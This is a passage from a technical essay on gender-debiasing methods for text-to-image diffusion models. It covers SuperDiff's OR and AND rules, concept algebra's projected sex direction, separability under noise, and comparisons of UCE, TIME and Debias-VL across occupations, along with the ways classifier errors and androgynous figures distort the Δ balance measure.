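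The OR rule depends on how likely the current noisy image is under each prompt, which a diffusion model doesn't provide. The score gives the slope of the log-density but not its value. Du and colleagues point out that one cannot build a mixture from scores alone. They trained models that output a density, but only up to an unknown constant, and assumed that this constant was equal across the models they mixed. Any other ratio between the constants would have changed the proportions of the mixture.

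SuperDiff recovers the height by keeping a running total, much as a hiker can work out the altitude from a known starting point and the slope of every step. For the two nurse prompts, the OR rule would run as follows:

1. The program draws pure noise. Both prompts give it the same density, so *D*, the logarithm of the female density divided by the male density, starts at 0.
2. The network computes the male score *s_m* and the female score *s_f* for the current image.
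3. The program sets the weight on the female score to κ = *e*ᴰ/(1 + *e*ᴰ) and gives the rest to the male score.
4. It combines the two scores, takes a denoising step and adds fresh noise.
5. It updates both log-densities from the step just taken and returns to step 2.

The update in the last step uses only quantities that the program already has. If *f* is the drift of the noising process, *g* the strength of its noise and *d*τ the length of the step, each log-density changes by

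$$d\log q = s\cdot dx + \Big(\nabla\!\cdot f + \big(f - \tfrac{g^2}{2}s\big)\cdot s\Big)\,d\tau .$$

The first term is the slope times the movement *dx*, and the rest accounts for the drop in noise level. If the scores are exact, the formula is exact for very small steps in any direction the sampler takes.

Subtracting the male version from the female one, and inserting the step that the sampler actually takes, leaves a short equation for *D*:

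$$dD = g^2\big(\kappa - \tfrac12\big)\,\|s_f - s_m\|^2\,d\tau \;+\; g\,(s_f - s_m)\cdot dW .$$

Here *dW* is the fresh noise, and *D* measures how strongly the image favours a woman. The plain average keeps κ at one half, so the first term vanishes and *D* drifts at random. Under OR, κ rises above one half as soon as *D* is positive, so the first term increases *D* further and a slight lean towards a woman grows into a clear woman. When *D* is negative, the same process produces a clear man. AND sets κ at every step so that the two terms cancel and *D* stays at 0. On the line with two humps, only *x* = 0 is equally likely under both, so AND would hold every figure at the midpoint, whereas averaging lets them scatter.

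AND may therefore be a better way to get androgynous figures than the averaging that Wang and colleagues used. Skreta and colleagues compared the two methods in Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 20 pairs of concepts, such as a sunflower and a lemon. They scored each picture against both concepts and kept the lower score. In a test where a second model answers questions about the picture, AND scored 39.9, averaging scored 32.5, and a single prompt of the form "a sunflower that looks like a lemon" scored 27.6. AND also led on the other two measures, though by less. Averaging often produced pictures that showed only one concept or were of poorer quality. It is unclear whether AND's advantage carries over to faces, since a male and a female nurse have much more in common than a flower and a fruit.

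### Choosing a proportion with OR

Only the third step has to change if one wants a particular share of women. For a share ω, the weight becomes

$$\kappa = \frac{\omega\,e^{D}}{(1-\omega) + \omega\,e^{D}} .$$

With ω = 0.3, every run starts with a weight of 0.3 on the female score. As the figures take shape, the weight should approach 1 in about 30% of the runs and 0 in the others. The published algorithm can produce the same weights with its bias setting. At the standard temperature, where the weights follow the densities directly, this requires a bias of ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, on the female prompt. At higher temperatures, this formula no longer gives the bias needed for a chosen share.

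This works only if the running total is accurate. If *D* were too high by 1 while the figures were settling, the odds used for the weights would be 2.7 times too large, and a weight that should be 50% would be 73%. Guidance is a likely source of error because a guided score is not the true score of any noised distribution, so the total is a density in name only.

Nobody appears to have tested the OR rule on men and women. Skreta and colleagues tested it on proteins and on CIFAR-10, where they trained one model on five categories and a second on the other five. With fresh noise during sampling, the models alone had FIDs of 15.33 and 13.50, and OR lowered the FID to 4.00. Choosing one of the models at random for each picture gave 3.99, as expected if both procedures sample the same mixture. FID measures image quality, not how closely the shares of the categories matched a target. Still, these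 results suggest that choosing randomly between "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" before each picture would work as well as OR, with half as many prompt-conditioned predictions and no densities to track.

The literature on bias has largely gone another way. d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, compare their method with 13 others for correcting demographic imbalances in diffusion models, and SuperDiff is not among them. One of the 13 comes close to the OR rule. *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) describes a test on a model of celebrity faces, with an even split between men and women as the target. At each step, the program adds the gradient of

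$$\log\left(\frac{p(\text{male}\mid\hat y_0)}{2\,p(\text{male})} + \frac{p(\text{female}\mid\hat y_0)}{2\,p(\text{female})}\right),$$

where *ŷ*₀ is the provisional clean image and *p*(male) is the share of men among 10,000 pictures from the unedited model. For clean images, Bayes' rule shows that multiplying the model's density by the expression in brackets gives half the density for men plus half the density for women, the same target as OR with equal weights. A classifier supplies the probabilities, so the program doesn't have to track any densities. But the classifier learned from clean photographs and should work best when little noise remains, whereas a figure's sex usually settles while the image is still heavily blurred.

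## When the sex subspace cannot be separated from the rest of the image

The mathematician and nurse edits both borrowed their sex direction from the prompts "a man" and "a woman". Wang and colleagues also tried borrowing one from deer. They took the difference between the scores for "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass", built the projection Π from it, and tried to make a nurse male:

$$s_{\text{edit}} = (I-\Pi)\,s[\text{a portrait of a nurse}] + \Pi\,s[\text{a man}].$$

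The edit did not change the nurse's sex. This was expected because sex and species are not causally separable. For example, antlers are a male trait in deer but not in humans.

The evidence is one set of sample pictures, and it has other possible explanations. The network computes the deer scores on a noisy picture that is turning into a nurse, which is an odd input for a prompt about deer. The model may also draw male and female deer much alike. Applying the same direction to a picture of a deer would have shown whether it works on deer, but the paper describes no such control.

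### How a wrong direction fails

A little geometry shows what to expect from a borrowed direction. Suppose that the correct sex direction for the nurse is *v*, that the edit uses *u* instead, and that the two meet at an angle θ. Both have length 1. If the reference score differs from the original only in sex, by an amount δ*v*, the edit adds

$$(u\cdot \delta v)\,u = \delta\cos\theta\; u .$$

The edit has a component δcos²θ along *v*, which changes the figure's sex, and a component δ sin θ cos θ perpendicular to *v*, which changes something else.

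| Angle between the directions | Share of the sex change achieved | Size of the unwanted change, relative to the intended one |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0% |
| 30° | 75% | 43% |
| 45° | 50% | 50% |
| 60° | 25% | 43% |
| 80° | 3% | 17% |

An unrelated direction does almost nothing. A compressed Stable Diffusion image has 16,384 numbers, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/128 with any given direction and would achieve less than a hundredth of a percent of the intended change. The deer result looks like this failure. A partly right direction does more damage because it changes the figure's sex and other features together. If the signs of sex vary between occupations, a direction derived from "a man" and "a woman" is likely to be only partly right.

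### Signs of sex that depend on the occupation

Chakraborty and colleagues measured this variation in finished pictures. Their same-seed pairs of men and women covered 20 occupations, and they had a vision-language model describe each picture without mentioning gender. They also generated pairs without any occupation. If β_*p* is the average difference between the woman and the man in occupation *p*, and β_∅ is the difference without an occupation, then

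$$\beta_p = \beta_\varnothing + (\beta_p - \beta_\varnothing).$$

The term in brackets is the part that depends on the occupation. It would be zero if men and women differed in the same way in every occupation.

In plain portraits, women had bare shoulders more often than men by about 60 percentage points, but the difference disappeared when they wore work clothes. Head pose was the same for men and women in plain portraits but differed once the prompt named an occupation, with men more often looking down at their work. Men were also shown with tools more often, such as the firefighter's hose and the judge's gavel, and a male hairdresser appeared in a barbershop.

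After correcting for multiple comparisons, Chakraborty and colleagues found 51 such occupation-dependent differences in pose, activity, framing and objects in Stable Diffusion 2.0, 288 in FLUX.1, 561 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 823 in PixArt-Σ. Of these models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the closest to the one Wang and colleagues edited, so newer models may be harder to edit without changing other parts of the image.

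Generated men and women differ in apparent age whether or not the prompt names an occupation. Women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and model, by 1.8 to 9.1 years on average depending on the model. In PixArt-Σ's images, female janitors looked 23.7 years younger than male ones. In the other three models, the age gap was larger for higher-paid occupations.

The audit left hair length, beards and make-up out of these differences because it counted them as signs of the gender that the prompt had requested. These features may also depend on occupation. A surgical cap hides long hair, for example, so the figure's sex would have to show in the face.

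Causal separability holds only approximately for sex and occupation. To explain the bare shoulders under exact separability, we could suppose that the painter's assistant who knows the sitter's sex always chooses a strapless dress for a woman, and that the assistant who knows her occupation may cover it with overalls. But the theory requires every feature to be recoverable from the finished picture, and nobody can see a dress under overalls. We can't determine the size of the error in the score from measurements on pictures.

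### When "a man" and "a woman" differ in more than sex

Plain portraits of men and women differ in age and bare shoulders, so the direction from "a man" to "a woman" presumably includes both differences. *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) shows differences in presentation even between "a man riding a bike" and "a woman riding a bike". According to *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023), objects that the prompt doesn't mention appear at different rates for men and women. An edit that turns a male mathematician into a woman may therefore also make her younger or change what is on her desk. This is an inference, since none of these studies examined edited scores.

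A score with only two numbers shows how the mistake works. Let the first number stand for sex, with higher values more female, and the second for the formality of the clothes. Suppose that the model puts men in suits more often, so that the difference between "a woman" and "a man" is (4, −3). The direction is then *u* = (0.8, −0.6), and two things can go wrong:

- The reference differs from the original only in sex, by (5, 0). The edit adds 4*u* = (3.2, −2.4), which makes the figure more female but also makes the clothes less formal.
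- The reference differs only in clothes, by (0, −5). The edit adds 3*u* = (2.4, −1.8), so the figure becomes more female although the two prompts agree about sex.

Even with a perfect direction, a suit in the noisy picture could raise the weight that the score for "a person" puts on the male score, much as a blackboard might. The program could measure this weight at each step from scores it already has:

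$$\pi = \frac{u\cdot(s_{\text{person}} - s_{\text{woman}})}{u\cdot(s_{\text{man}} - s_{\text{woman}})} .$$

The formula assumes that the three prompts differ only in sex. One could test this by adding a suit to the prompt and checking whether π rises before the face has formed.

An independent test by Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, gives some indirect evidence. They applied concept algebra to 36 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 160 images for each. Half of the test used plain prompts such as "photo of carpenter", and the other half added a setting, such as a workshop. Their measure of imbalance is 0 for an even split and 1 when every figure has the same sex. They also compared the area outside the figure in each edited image with the same area in the unedited image from the same seed. The table converts their average for this comparison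 into a typical error per pixel, as a share of the full brightness range.

| Edit | Imbalance, plain prompt | Imbalance, with setting | Background error, plain prompt | Background error, with setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Concept algebra, reference "person" | 0.59 | 0.69 | 9% | 15% |
| Concept algebra, references "female person" and "male person" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 11% | 18% |
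| Park and colleagues' own method | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2% | 3% |

The neutral reference reduced the imbalance only a little, and hardly at all when the prompt named a setting. This is consistent with the surroundings affecting the weight on the male score, but the experiment was not designed to test that, and a longer prompt might weaken the edit for another reason. With explicit references, the surroundings have little influence on the weight, and the imbalance almost disappeared. The neutral reference therefore seems to be the main problem, since the sex direction could change the figures.

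The concept algebra edit with "person" changed the background substantially while barely changing the balance of the sexes. Some of the background change may be indirect, because a small change early in generation affects every later prediction. But the edit evidently disturbs the background more than changing a figure's sex requires, because Park and colleagues' own method disturbed it much less. Their method picks "female" or "male" at random for each picture, and a small trained module in the network's attention layers strengthens that attribute, mainly where the figure is.

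They also ran the edits on 14,926 captions of scenes without people. The FID distance from the unedited model's pictures was 2.41 with the "person" reference and 3.64 with the explicit ones, compared with 0.23 for their own method. These scenes resemble the deer case, because sex has no visible signs when nobody is in the picture. A program should probably apply the edit only to prompts that ask for a person.

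### What noise does to separate features

Two pixels are enough to show why separability at every noise level, which Wang and colleagues have to assume, is a stronger condition than separability in clean pictures. Let the first pixel be the sum of a sex feature and an occupation feature, and the second the occupation feature alone:

$$p_1 = y_Z + y_W, \qquad p_2 = y_W .$$

The pixels of a clean picture determine both features exactly, since *y_W* = *p*₂ and *y_Z* = *p*₁ − *p*₂. If independent noise ε₁ and ε₂ of equal strength is added to the pixels, the recovered occupation feature is wrong by ε₂ and the recovered sex feature by ε₁ − ε₂. Both errors contain ε₂, with opposite signs, so their correlation is −0.71. The probability of the noisy features therefore no longer splits into one factor for sex and another for occupation.

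Bradley and colleagues worked out when a sampler can still combine prompts correctly. They first choose which features should come from which prompt. A distribution *p̂* is then correct, or a "projective composition" of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, if the features φᵢ chosen for each prompt have the same distribution under *p̂* as under *pᵢ*. In their example, an oil painting of someone's dog should match photographs of the dog in content and oil paintings in style. By the same definition, the edited images of mathematicians should have the same mix of men and women as images generated from "a person" and match images generated from "a portrait of a mathematician" in everything else.

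They prove that adding scores achieves this when the prompts form factorized conditionals. Under this condition, each prompt controls its own set of coordinates *Mᵢ*, and all other coordinates follow a common background distribution *p_b*:

$$p_i(x) = p_i(x_{M_i})\; p_b(x_{\text{rest}}).$$

One could then draw a picture for prompt *i* by drawing a background picture and replacing the values in *Mᵢ*. The sets must also be independent of one another in the background. Adding the difference *sᵢ* − *s_b* for each prompt to the background score *s_b* gives a sampler that fills each set according to its own prompt.

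The proof works because noise acts on each coordinate separately, so combining the noisy distributions gives the same result as combining the clean ones and then adding noise. This is still true after rotating the coordinates, but not after a transformation like the one in the two-pixel example. After such a transformation, the combined scores at successive noise levels might not belong to noisy versions of a single distribution. Bradley and colleagues prove that the combined distribution can change abruptly between nearby noise levels even when each of its parts changes smoothly.

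This explains why yellow objects combined with some colours but not with others in their experiment. Yellow objects differ from the gray background mainly in the blue channel. Blue, cyan and magenta, which did combine with yellow, match the background in that channel, so they and yellow use different coordinates. In a simpler experiment with coloured squares, combining red with blue gave a square of each colour, while combining red with yellow gave only a yellow square. Red is (1, 0, 0) in RGB and yellow is (1, 1, 0), so they overlap in the red channel.

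### What carries over to the projection edit

These experiments all add scores, whereas concept algebra replaces part of a score, but the guarantee for separate coordinates should still hold. If sex had its own coordinates, possibly after a rotation, the difference between "a man" and "a woman" would lie entirely within them. Other differences between the original and reference prompts would be perpendicular to that difference and could not affect the edit. The problem with correlated noise also applies to concept algebra, because both methods rely on the score being a sum of separate parts at every noise level.

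The more general guarantee for clean pictures applies only to adding scores. Adding scores multiplies and divides probability densities, and any stretching of the features cancels out. A projection depends on angles, which stretching changes, so it can remove some of the occupation part even when the concepts are fully separable.

Adding scores also works poorly when two prompts compete for the same features. Bradley and colleagues successfully combined "photo of a dog" with "photo, with red hat" in SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, but combining "photo of a dog" with "photo of a horse" gave strange results. Adding "a woman" to "a king" creates a similar conflict over sex. Concept algebra avoids this conflict by first removing the sex part of the original score.

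We can partly test whether real models keep concepts apart. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) studies local conditional scores, in which the score at each pixel depends only on certain other pixels and certain parts of the prompt. The paper proves that, with matching sets of pixels, a model has such scores exactly when each part of the prompt controls its own set independently. It also proves that approximate separation of this kind improves as noise increases. This is encouraging for editing sex, which forms early in generation, when noise is high.

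SDXL showed little of this structure in its pixels. Bradley gave it a prompt that placed a horse between a dog and a cat and removed the words one at a time. Each word had nearly the same influence on the score in different parts of the picture, and the model rarely placed all three animals correctly.

The result was more favourable for the network's internal activity. Bradley measured how 24 prompts naming animals, art styles, foods and accessories each changed this activity relative to an empty prompt. If the categories were fully separate, changes from different categories would be perpendicular, with a cosine of 0. The average cosine was 0.27 to 0.33 between categories and 0.41 to 0.47 within them, so the categories were only partly separate. None of the prompts specified a sex, and concept algebra acts on the score, not on this internal activity.

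### Whether approximate separation is enough

Defenders of concept algebra can reply that it doesn't need perfect separation. The direction from "a man" and "a woman" changed the sex of kings and mathematicians and made nurses androgynous. The result with explicit references is stronger evidence because it covers 36 occupations. If Park and colleagues had tossed a coin to choose the reference for each of the 160 images, chance would have left an average imbalance of about 0.06. Their imbalance of 0.02 suggests that they used each reference for half of the images and that nearly all the generated people had the requested sex. If they kept the original spanning prompts, one direction worked across very different occupations.

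The audit of men and women at work also offers some support. For each occupation, Chakraborty and colleagues used the other 19 to calculate the typical difference between women and men in pose, activity and objects. The average difference in the remaining occupation was in the same direction in all 80 combinations of occupation and model, although in 18 of them it was too small to rule out chance. They also tried averaging the predictions for a man and a woman in the early steps and then switching to the requested gender. This removed 58 to 72% of the occupation-dependent differences in pose, activity and objects, and 95 to 100% of the figures still had the requested gender. Differences in expression, clothing and jewelry, taken together, fell by only 13 to 28%.

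Slightly imperfect separation may also do only limited harm. In a toy example, Bradley and colleagues added the scores of two conditions that should have produced four kinds of sample equally often. When the directions for the two conditions met at 45 degrees, the sampler hardly ever produced two of the four kinds. At about 73 degrees, it produced those two slightly less often than it should have. Such an error could be hard to notice in portraits, because each picture might look fine even though the proportion of women was wrong.

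The successful edits show that the sex direction can change a figure's sex, but they don't show that it leaves everything else alone. A direct test would compare four scores at the same noisy image:

$$\big(s[\text{male nurse}] - s[\text{female nurse}]\big) - \big(s[\text{male mathematician}] - s[\text{female mathematician}]\big).$$

If sex and occupation were separable and the prompts differed in nothing else, the result would be zero at every noise level. Its size relative to either difference would measure how far sex and occupation are from being separable.

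If the failure turned out to be large, building the subspace from prompts that name the occupation would work better for images of a nurse, but it might bring in other stereotypes. A direction computed from "a man" and "a woman" probably includes bare shoulders, which don't belong in a picture of a nurse at work. A direction computed from "a male firefighter" and "a female firefighter" would avoid that, but it might make the man hold the hose and the woman pose for the camera.

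## How far the edit evens out the sexes across occupations

An imperfect sex direction can still be useful if it brings the proportion of men and women close to the target. Wang and colleagues published sample portraits but no counts of men and women. Gandikota and colleagues counted them when comparing concept algebra with their own method, unified concept editing (UCE), which changes some of the network's weights. They used Stable Diffusion and occupations from WinoBias, a data set of jobs that carry gender stereotypes. Their full table covers 36 occupations, with 250 images for each.

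They labelled the images with CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. As a classifier, CLIP compares each picture with two descriptions, such as "a man" and "a woman", and the better match becomes the label, so every person pictured is counted as one sex or the other.

### Reading Δ as a split

The results are given as a deviation from the desired proportion,

$$\Delta = \frac{|p_{\text{desired}} - p_{\text{actual}}|}{p_{\text{desired}}}.$$

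With a target of 50%, Δ is the same whether one counts men or women, and the larger group makes up (1 + Δ)/2 of the images. The unedited model had an average Δ of 0.67, or a split of roughly 84 to 16. Concept algebra lowered the average to 0.43, or roughly 72 to 28, removing a little over a third of the imbalance.

Δ has no sign, so a value of 0.38 for sheriffs could mean 69% men, or 69% women if the edit went too far. The average Δ also differs from the imbalance in all the images taken together. If half the occupations showed only men and the other half only women, the average Δ would be 1 even though the whole collection was evenly split.

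Even if a method made the model equally likely to generate a man or a woman, Δ measured on 250 images would average about 0.05 rather than zero, because of chance.

### Sheriffs changed, nurses hardly did

The average conceals very different results for different occupations. The table gives a selection.

| Occupation | Δ before | Δ after | Larger group before | Larger group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
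| Baker | 0.81 | 0.19 | 90.5% | 59.5% |
| Driver | 0.97 | 0.20 | 98.5% | 60% |
| CEO | 0.87 | 0.25 | 93.5% | 62.5% |
| Sheriff | 0.99 | 0.38 | 99.5% | 69% |
| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.40 | 89% | 70% |
| Mechanic | 0.99 | 0.65 | 99.5% | 82.5% |
| Librarian | 0.86 | 0.66 | 93% | 83% |
| Carpenter | 0.92 | 0.84 | 96% | 92% |
| Receptionist | 0.99 | 0.90 | 99.5% | 95% |
| Nurse | 0.99 | 0.91 | 99.5% | 95.5% |
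| Construction worker | 1.00 | 0.95 | 100% | 97.5% |
| Teacher | 0.42 | 0.46 | 71% | 73% |
| Counselor | 0.06 | 0.30 | 53% | 65% |
| Average of all 36 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 83.5% | 71.5% |

Some of these values are uncertain. The value for sheriff is 0.38 ± 0.22, so the split could be anywhere from 58/42 to 80/20. But the difference between drivers and nurses is too large to be due to sampling error.

The reason the edit worked for some occupations and not others is unclear. If the reference was a neutral prompt such as "a person", a nurse's scrubs or a builder's hard hat in the noisy image could have shifted its score back towards the usual sex. But a sheriff's hat and badge should have had the same effect, yet the edit changed the sheriffs a great deal.

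Stereotypically female occupations may have been harder to change. Among the sixteen occupations that started with a Δ of 0.85 or more, the average fell from 0.93 to 0.76 for the five stereotypically female ones (nurses, receptionists, housekeepers, secretaries and librarians) and from 0.94 to 0.59 for the eleven stereotypically male ones. Five occupations are too few to be sure that the difference is real, but a reference prompt that produced more women than men could cause it.

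Seven occupations became less balanced. For cashiers, teachers, assistants, clerks and designers, Δ rose by 0.04 or less, which is well within chance, and for attendants it rose from 0.13 to 0.23. Counselors showed the clearest change, from a 53-47 split to 65-35. An even reference should leave an even occupation unchanged, so the reference may have been skewed, or something in the images of counselors may have shifted the split. But clerks and writers also started near an even split and stayed there.

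### The missing reference prompt

Gandikota and colleagues do not report the spanning prompts, the reference prompt or the other settings they used for concept algebra. This makes the 0.43 hard to interpret, because the reference prompt determines the edit's target proportion.

Small differences in wording can change that aim a lot. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, had people label about 2,000 Stable Diffusion portraits from four prompts that begin "A photo with the face of". Women made up 54.8% of the portraits for "a person", 26.2% for "a human being", 22.6% for "one person" and 18.6% for "an individual".

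If the edit worked perfectly, every occupation would have the same proportion of women as the reference prompt. Δ would then be about 0.10 for every occupation if the reference were "a person" (54.8% women), but 0.63 if it were "an individual" (18.6% women), which is hardly better than the unedited model's average. A high Δ can therefore result from a poor choice of reference as well as a failure of the projection.

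### How the rival methods did

In the same comparison, Debias-VL, which edits the text embedding, had an average Δ of 0.55. TIME, an earlier way of editing the network's weights, had 0.44, and UCE had 0.22, or a split of 61 to 39. Gandikota and colleagues also added the part of UCE that protects other concepts from change to TIME, which lowered TIME's average to 0.31.

Concept algebra and TIME have almost the same average Δ but failed on different occupations. After editing with concept algebra, eight occupations had a Δ above 0.7, including nurses and construction workers. With TIME, only counselors did, and TIME had raised their Δ from 0.06 to 0.74. TIME corrected the most skewed occupations more reliably but skewed several that had been fairly even.

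UCE had the best average, but concept algebra came closer to an even split in 13 of the 36 occupations, including lawyers (0.13 against UCE's 0.30) and supervisors (0.07 against 0.26).

UCE also had an advantage in the test. Its program generates trial images for the listed occupations, uses CLIP to count the men and women, and adjusts the weights until the count is close to the target. CLIP was also used to evaluate the final images. The published procedure for concept algebra includes no such feedback and no adjustment for particular occupations.

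Concept algebra did better than UCE on a different list of occupations, reversing the order. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) tested the methods on 50 occupations, from senator to fence erector, with 60 images each. They used the prompt "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person" and applied their own classifier to the largest face in each image. Their measure is the difference between the shares of men and women, which equals Δ when there are two sexes and the target is 50%. Concept algebra lowered it from 0.67 to 0.47, while UCE, which they had tuned on the 37 occupations from its original paper, lowered it to 0.59.

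Park and colleagues also used the 36 WinoBias occupations, and UCE was ahead again. The table compares the three tests. For the test by Park and colleagues, it shows the results for concept algebra with "person" as the neutral reference.

| Test | Unedited | Concept algebra | UCE | Testers' own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.22 (UCE) |
| Shen and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
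| Park and colleagues, plain prompts | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Park and colleagues, prompts with a setting | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.06 |

Each of the three groups was promoting its own method, and that method came first in the group's own test but did worse in other tests. For example, the method of Shen and colleagues had a Δ of 0.23 in their own test and 0.48 in the plain-prompt test by Park and colleagues. The tests needn't have been unfair, since people know best how to tune what they built. But the inventors of concept algebra didn't run a test of this kind, so their method lacked that advantage.

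The choice of reference prompt made more difference than the choice among most of these methods. When Park and colleagues also tried explicit references, concept algebra's Δ fell to 0.02.

The number of images also affects comparisons between the tests. With 60 images per occupation, a perfectly balanced model would have an average Δ of about 0.10 by chance alone, twice the figure for 250 images. Results for individual occupations vary even more between tests. For the unedited model, Gandikota and colleagues report a Δ of 0.82 for cooks and 0.99 for sheriffs, while Park and colleagues report 0.01 and 0.32. Prompts, seeds and model versions can all contribute to such differences, so the results for a single occupation are less reliable than the averages.

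Shen and colleagues also checked what else the edit changed. The mix of racial groups stayed almost the same, with an imbalance of 0.42 before the edit and 0.41 after. In the gender comparison, pictures edited with concept algebra resembled the unedited ones slightly more than pictures edited with any other method did. Part of that resemblance arises because concept algebra leaves some men as men, and those pictures change little.

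All three tests used Stable Diffusion, and at least the two later ones used version 1.5. Their averages may not hold for newer generators, where the differences between men and women depend more on the occupation.

### When ambiguity counts as balance

A hundred androgynous figures have a Δ of 0 if a classifier labels half of them male and the other half female, the same as fifty men and fifty women.

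Δ can mislead in a less obvious way when only some of the figures are ambiguous. Suppose a set of images shows 90 men and 10 women, which gives a Δ of 0.80. An edit makes 30 of the men ambiguous, and the classifier labels half of those 30 as women. The count is now 75 to 25 and Δ falls to 0.50, although the edit has added no figures that a viewer would call women.

Ordinary classifier errors have a milder form of the same effect. If the classifier mislabels a fraction *e* of the men and the same fraction of the women, then

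$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (1-2e)\,\Delta_{\text{true}} .$$

Such errors make any skewed set look more even than it is. At *e* = ½ the labels are random, and the measured Δ is zero whatever the true split. An edit that makes the sex of the figures harder to identify raises *e*, so it can lower the measured Δ without changing the true proportion. The classifier would have to mislabel about 18% of the edited figures for this effect alone to lower Δ from 0.67 to 0.43.

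That probably doesn't explain the whole improvement in the test by Gandikota and colleagues. The drivers' change from 0.97 to 0.20 would require an error rate of about 40%, and Wang and colleagues' portraits of mathematicians show recognizable men and women. But a neutral reference and an average of a male and a female score produce different kinds of picture, and without knowing which one they used, we can't rule out that some of the edited figures were androgynous.

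The same doubt applies to the explicit references in the test by Park and colleagues, who do not say whether they alternated between the two prompts or averaged the prompts' scores. Averaging is unlikely given the reported 0.02, because it would have produced ambiguous figures, and labeling those at random would have left at least as much chance imbalance as choosing a reference at random.

CLIP may not split ambiguous figures evenly between men and women, because it classifies the whole picture. It might label an ambiguous face above a nurse's uniform as a woman nearly every time, so a set of androgynous nurses could have a Δ close to 1. A classifier that is given only the face, like the one Shen and colleagues used, removes much of the influence of the rest of the picture.

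### How often classifiers are wrong

On ordinary portraits CLIP makes few mistakes. Teo and colleagues put its accuracy at 99.8% for women and 97.5% for men, using a collection of celebrity photographs. Its mistakes mostly run in one direction: it calls some men women but hardly ever the reverse. The measured share of women is therefore

$$\hat p_f = 0.998\,p_f + 0.025\,(1-p_f),$$

where *p_f* is the true share. Among the portraits of "an individual", hand labelling gave 18.6% women and CLIP gave 20.3%. In terms of Δ, this is 0.59 instead of 0.63. An error of that size doesn't threaten the difference between 0.67 and 0.43, but it matters for small changes. If all 250 construction workers were men and CLIP mislabelled 2.5% of them, it would report about six women and a Δ of 0.95, exactly the value after the edit. (The unedited value of 1.00 suggests that CLIP made almost no such mistakes on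 the original pictures.)

A weaker classifier can make a skewed generator look fair. Teo and colleagues tested a classifier that was 80% accurate on women and 92% accurate on men, using faces from StyleGAN2, an older type of image generator. People labeled 64.2% of the faces as women (Δ = 0.28), while the classifier labeled 53.2% as women (Δ = 0.06).

One can correct for known error rates by solving the equation for the true share:

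$$p_f = \frac{\hat p_f - 0.025}{0.998 - 0.025}.$$

This correction is the core of what Teo and colleagues call classifier error-aware measurement. For the four Stable Diffusion prompts, it reduced the average relative error in the measured share of women from 5.75% to 0.44%. But it requires the right error rates, and Teo and colleagues took theirs from photographs of real people. If an edit makes the sex of the people in the images more ambiguous, the error rates change and the correction no longer applies.

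An edit can also exploit a classifier's weaknesses. When Shen and colleagues retrained the image network to satisfy a gender classifier, the network produced some faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and the lead author saw as the other. They recommend retraining the part that processes text instead. They also noticed that correcting many kinds of prompt at once seemed to produce more pictures that blend male and female characteristics. Both observations show why the images need a check by eye even when Δ is low, although neither concerns concept algebra, which involves no training.

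### Telling a mixture from androgyny

The classifier's confidence contains information that the count throws away. Let *pᵢ* be the probability it gives that figure *i* is a woman, and let *p̄* be the average of these probabilities over *n* pictures. Then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{variety between pictures}} + \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{ambiguity within pictures}} .$$

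When the average is one half, the two terms add up to 0.25. Nearly all of this is variety if the set is an even mixture of clearly male and clearly female figures, with every *pᵢ* close to 0 or 1, and nearly all of it is ambiguity if the figures are androgynous, with every *pᵢ* near one half. Reporting the second term next to Δ would distinguish these cases without running the classifier again, since it has already computed the probabilities.

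This works only if the classifier gives low confidence to figures that people find ambiguous, and the example with two humps gave reason to doubt that it does. Teo and colleagues offer some reassurance, since their classifiers assigned random classes with low confidence to images that human labellers had rejected as unidentifiable. But most of those images were badly drawn, not well-drawn androgynous faces.

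The classifier's confidence can also be too high or too low overall. Teo and colleagues tried several standard adjustments on a classifier for another attribute. Temperature scaling, which rescales all the confidences together, brought them closest to the true frequencies. It doesn't change any labels, so Δ would stay the same while the ambiguity term became more accurate.

Human labels with an "unclear" option are more direct. Teo and colleagues had four people label each portrait as male, female or unidentifiable, and kept the majority label. All four agreed on 99% of the Stable Diffusion portraits, and only 1% were labelled unidentifiable. Unedited portraits evidently tend to show a clear man or woman, so a much larger unclear share after an edit would be easy to notice.

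Their instructions reserved the third option for low-quality pictures. A test of concept algebra would need to separate faces too distorted to judge from well-drawn faces that look neither clearly male nor clearly female. It could then report the share of ambiguous figures and calculate Δ from only the clearly male and clearly female ones. In the example with 60 men, 10 women and 30 ambiguous figures, the ambiguous share is 30% and Δ among the rest is 0.71, compared with the 0.50 that a forced choice would give.

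## Projecting sex out of the text embedding instead of the score

Concept algebra is slow because it has to find the sex direction again for every noisy image. The text embedding stays the same throughout a run, so a program could edit it just once. The program would find a sex direction from the embeddings of a few prompts, remove that direction from the embedding of the user's prompt, and generate the picture as usual. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) proposed such a method, known as Debias-VL, which later papers often use as a baseline.

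### The projection and its calibration

Debias-VL starts from prompts that describe only the unwanted attribute, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". If the embeddings of these prompts are the columns of a matrix *A*, then

$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

removes from any embedding *z* the part that is a combination of those columns.

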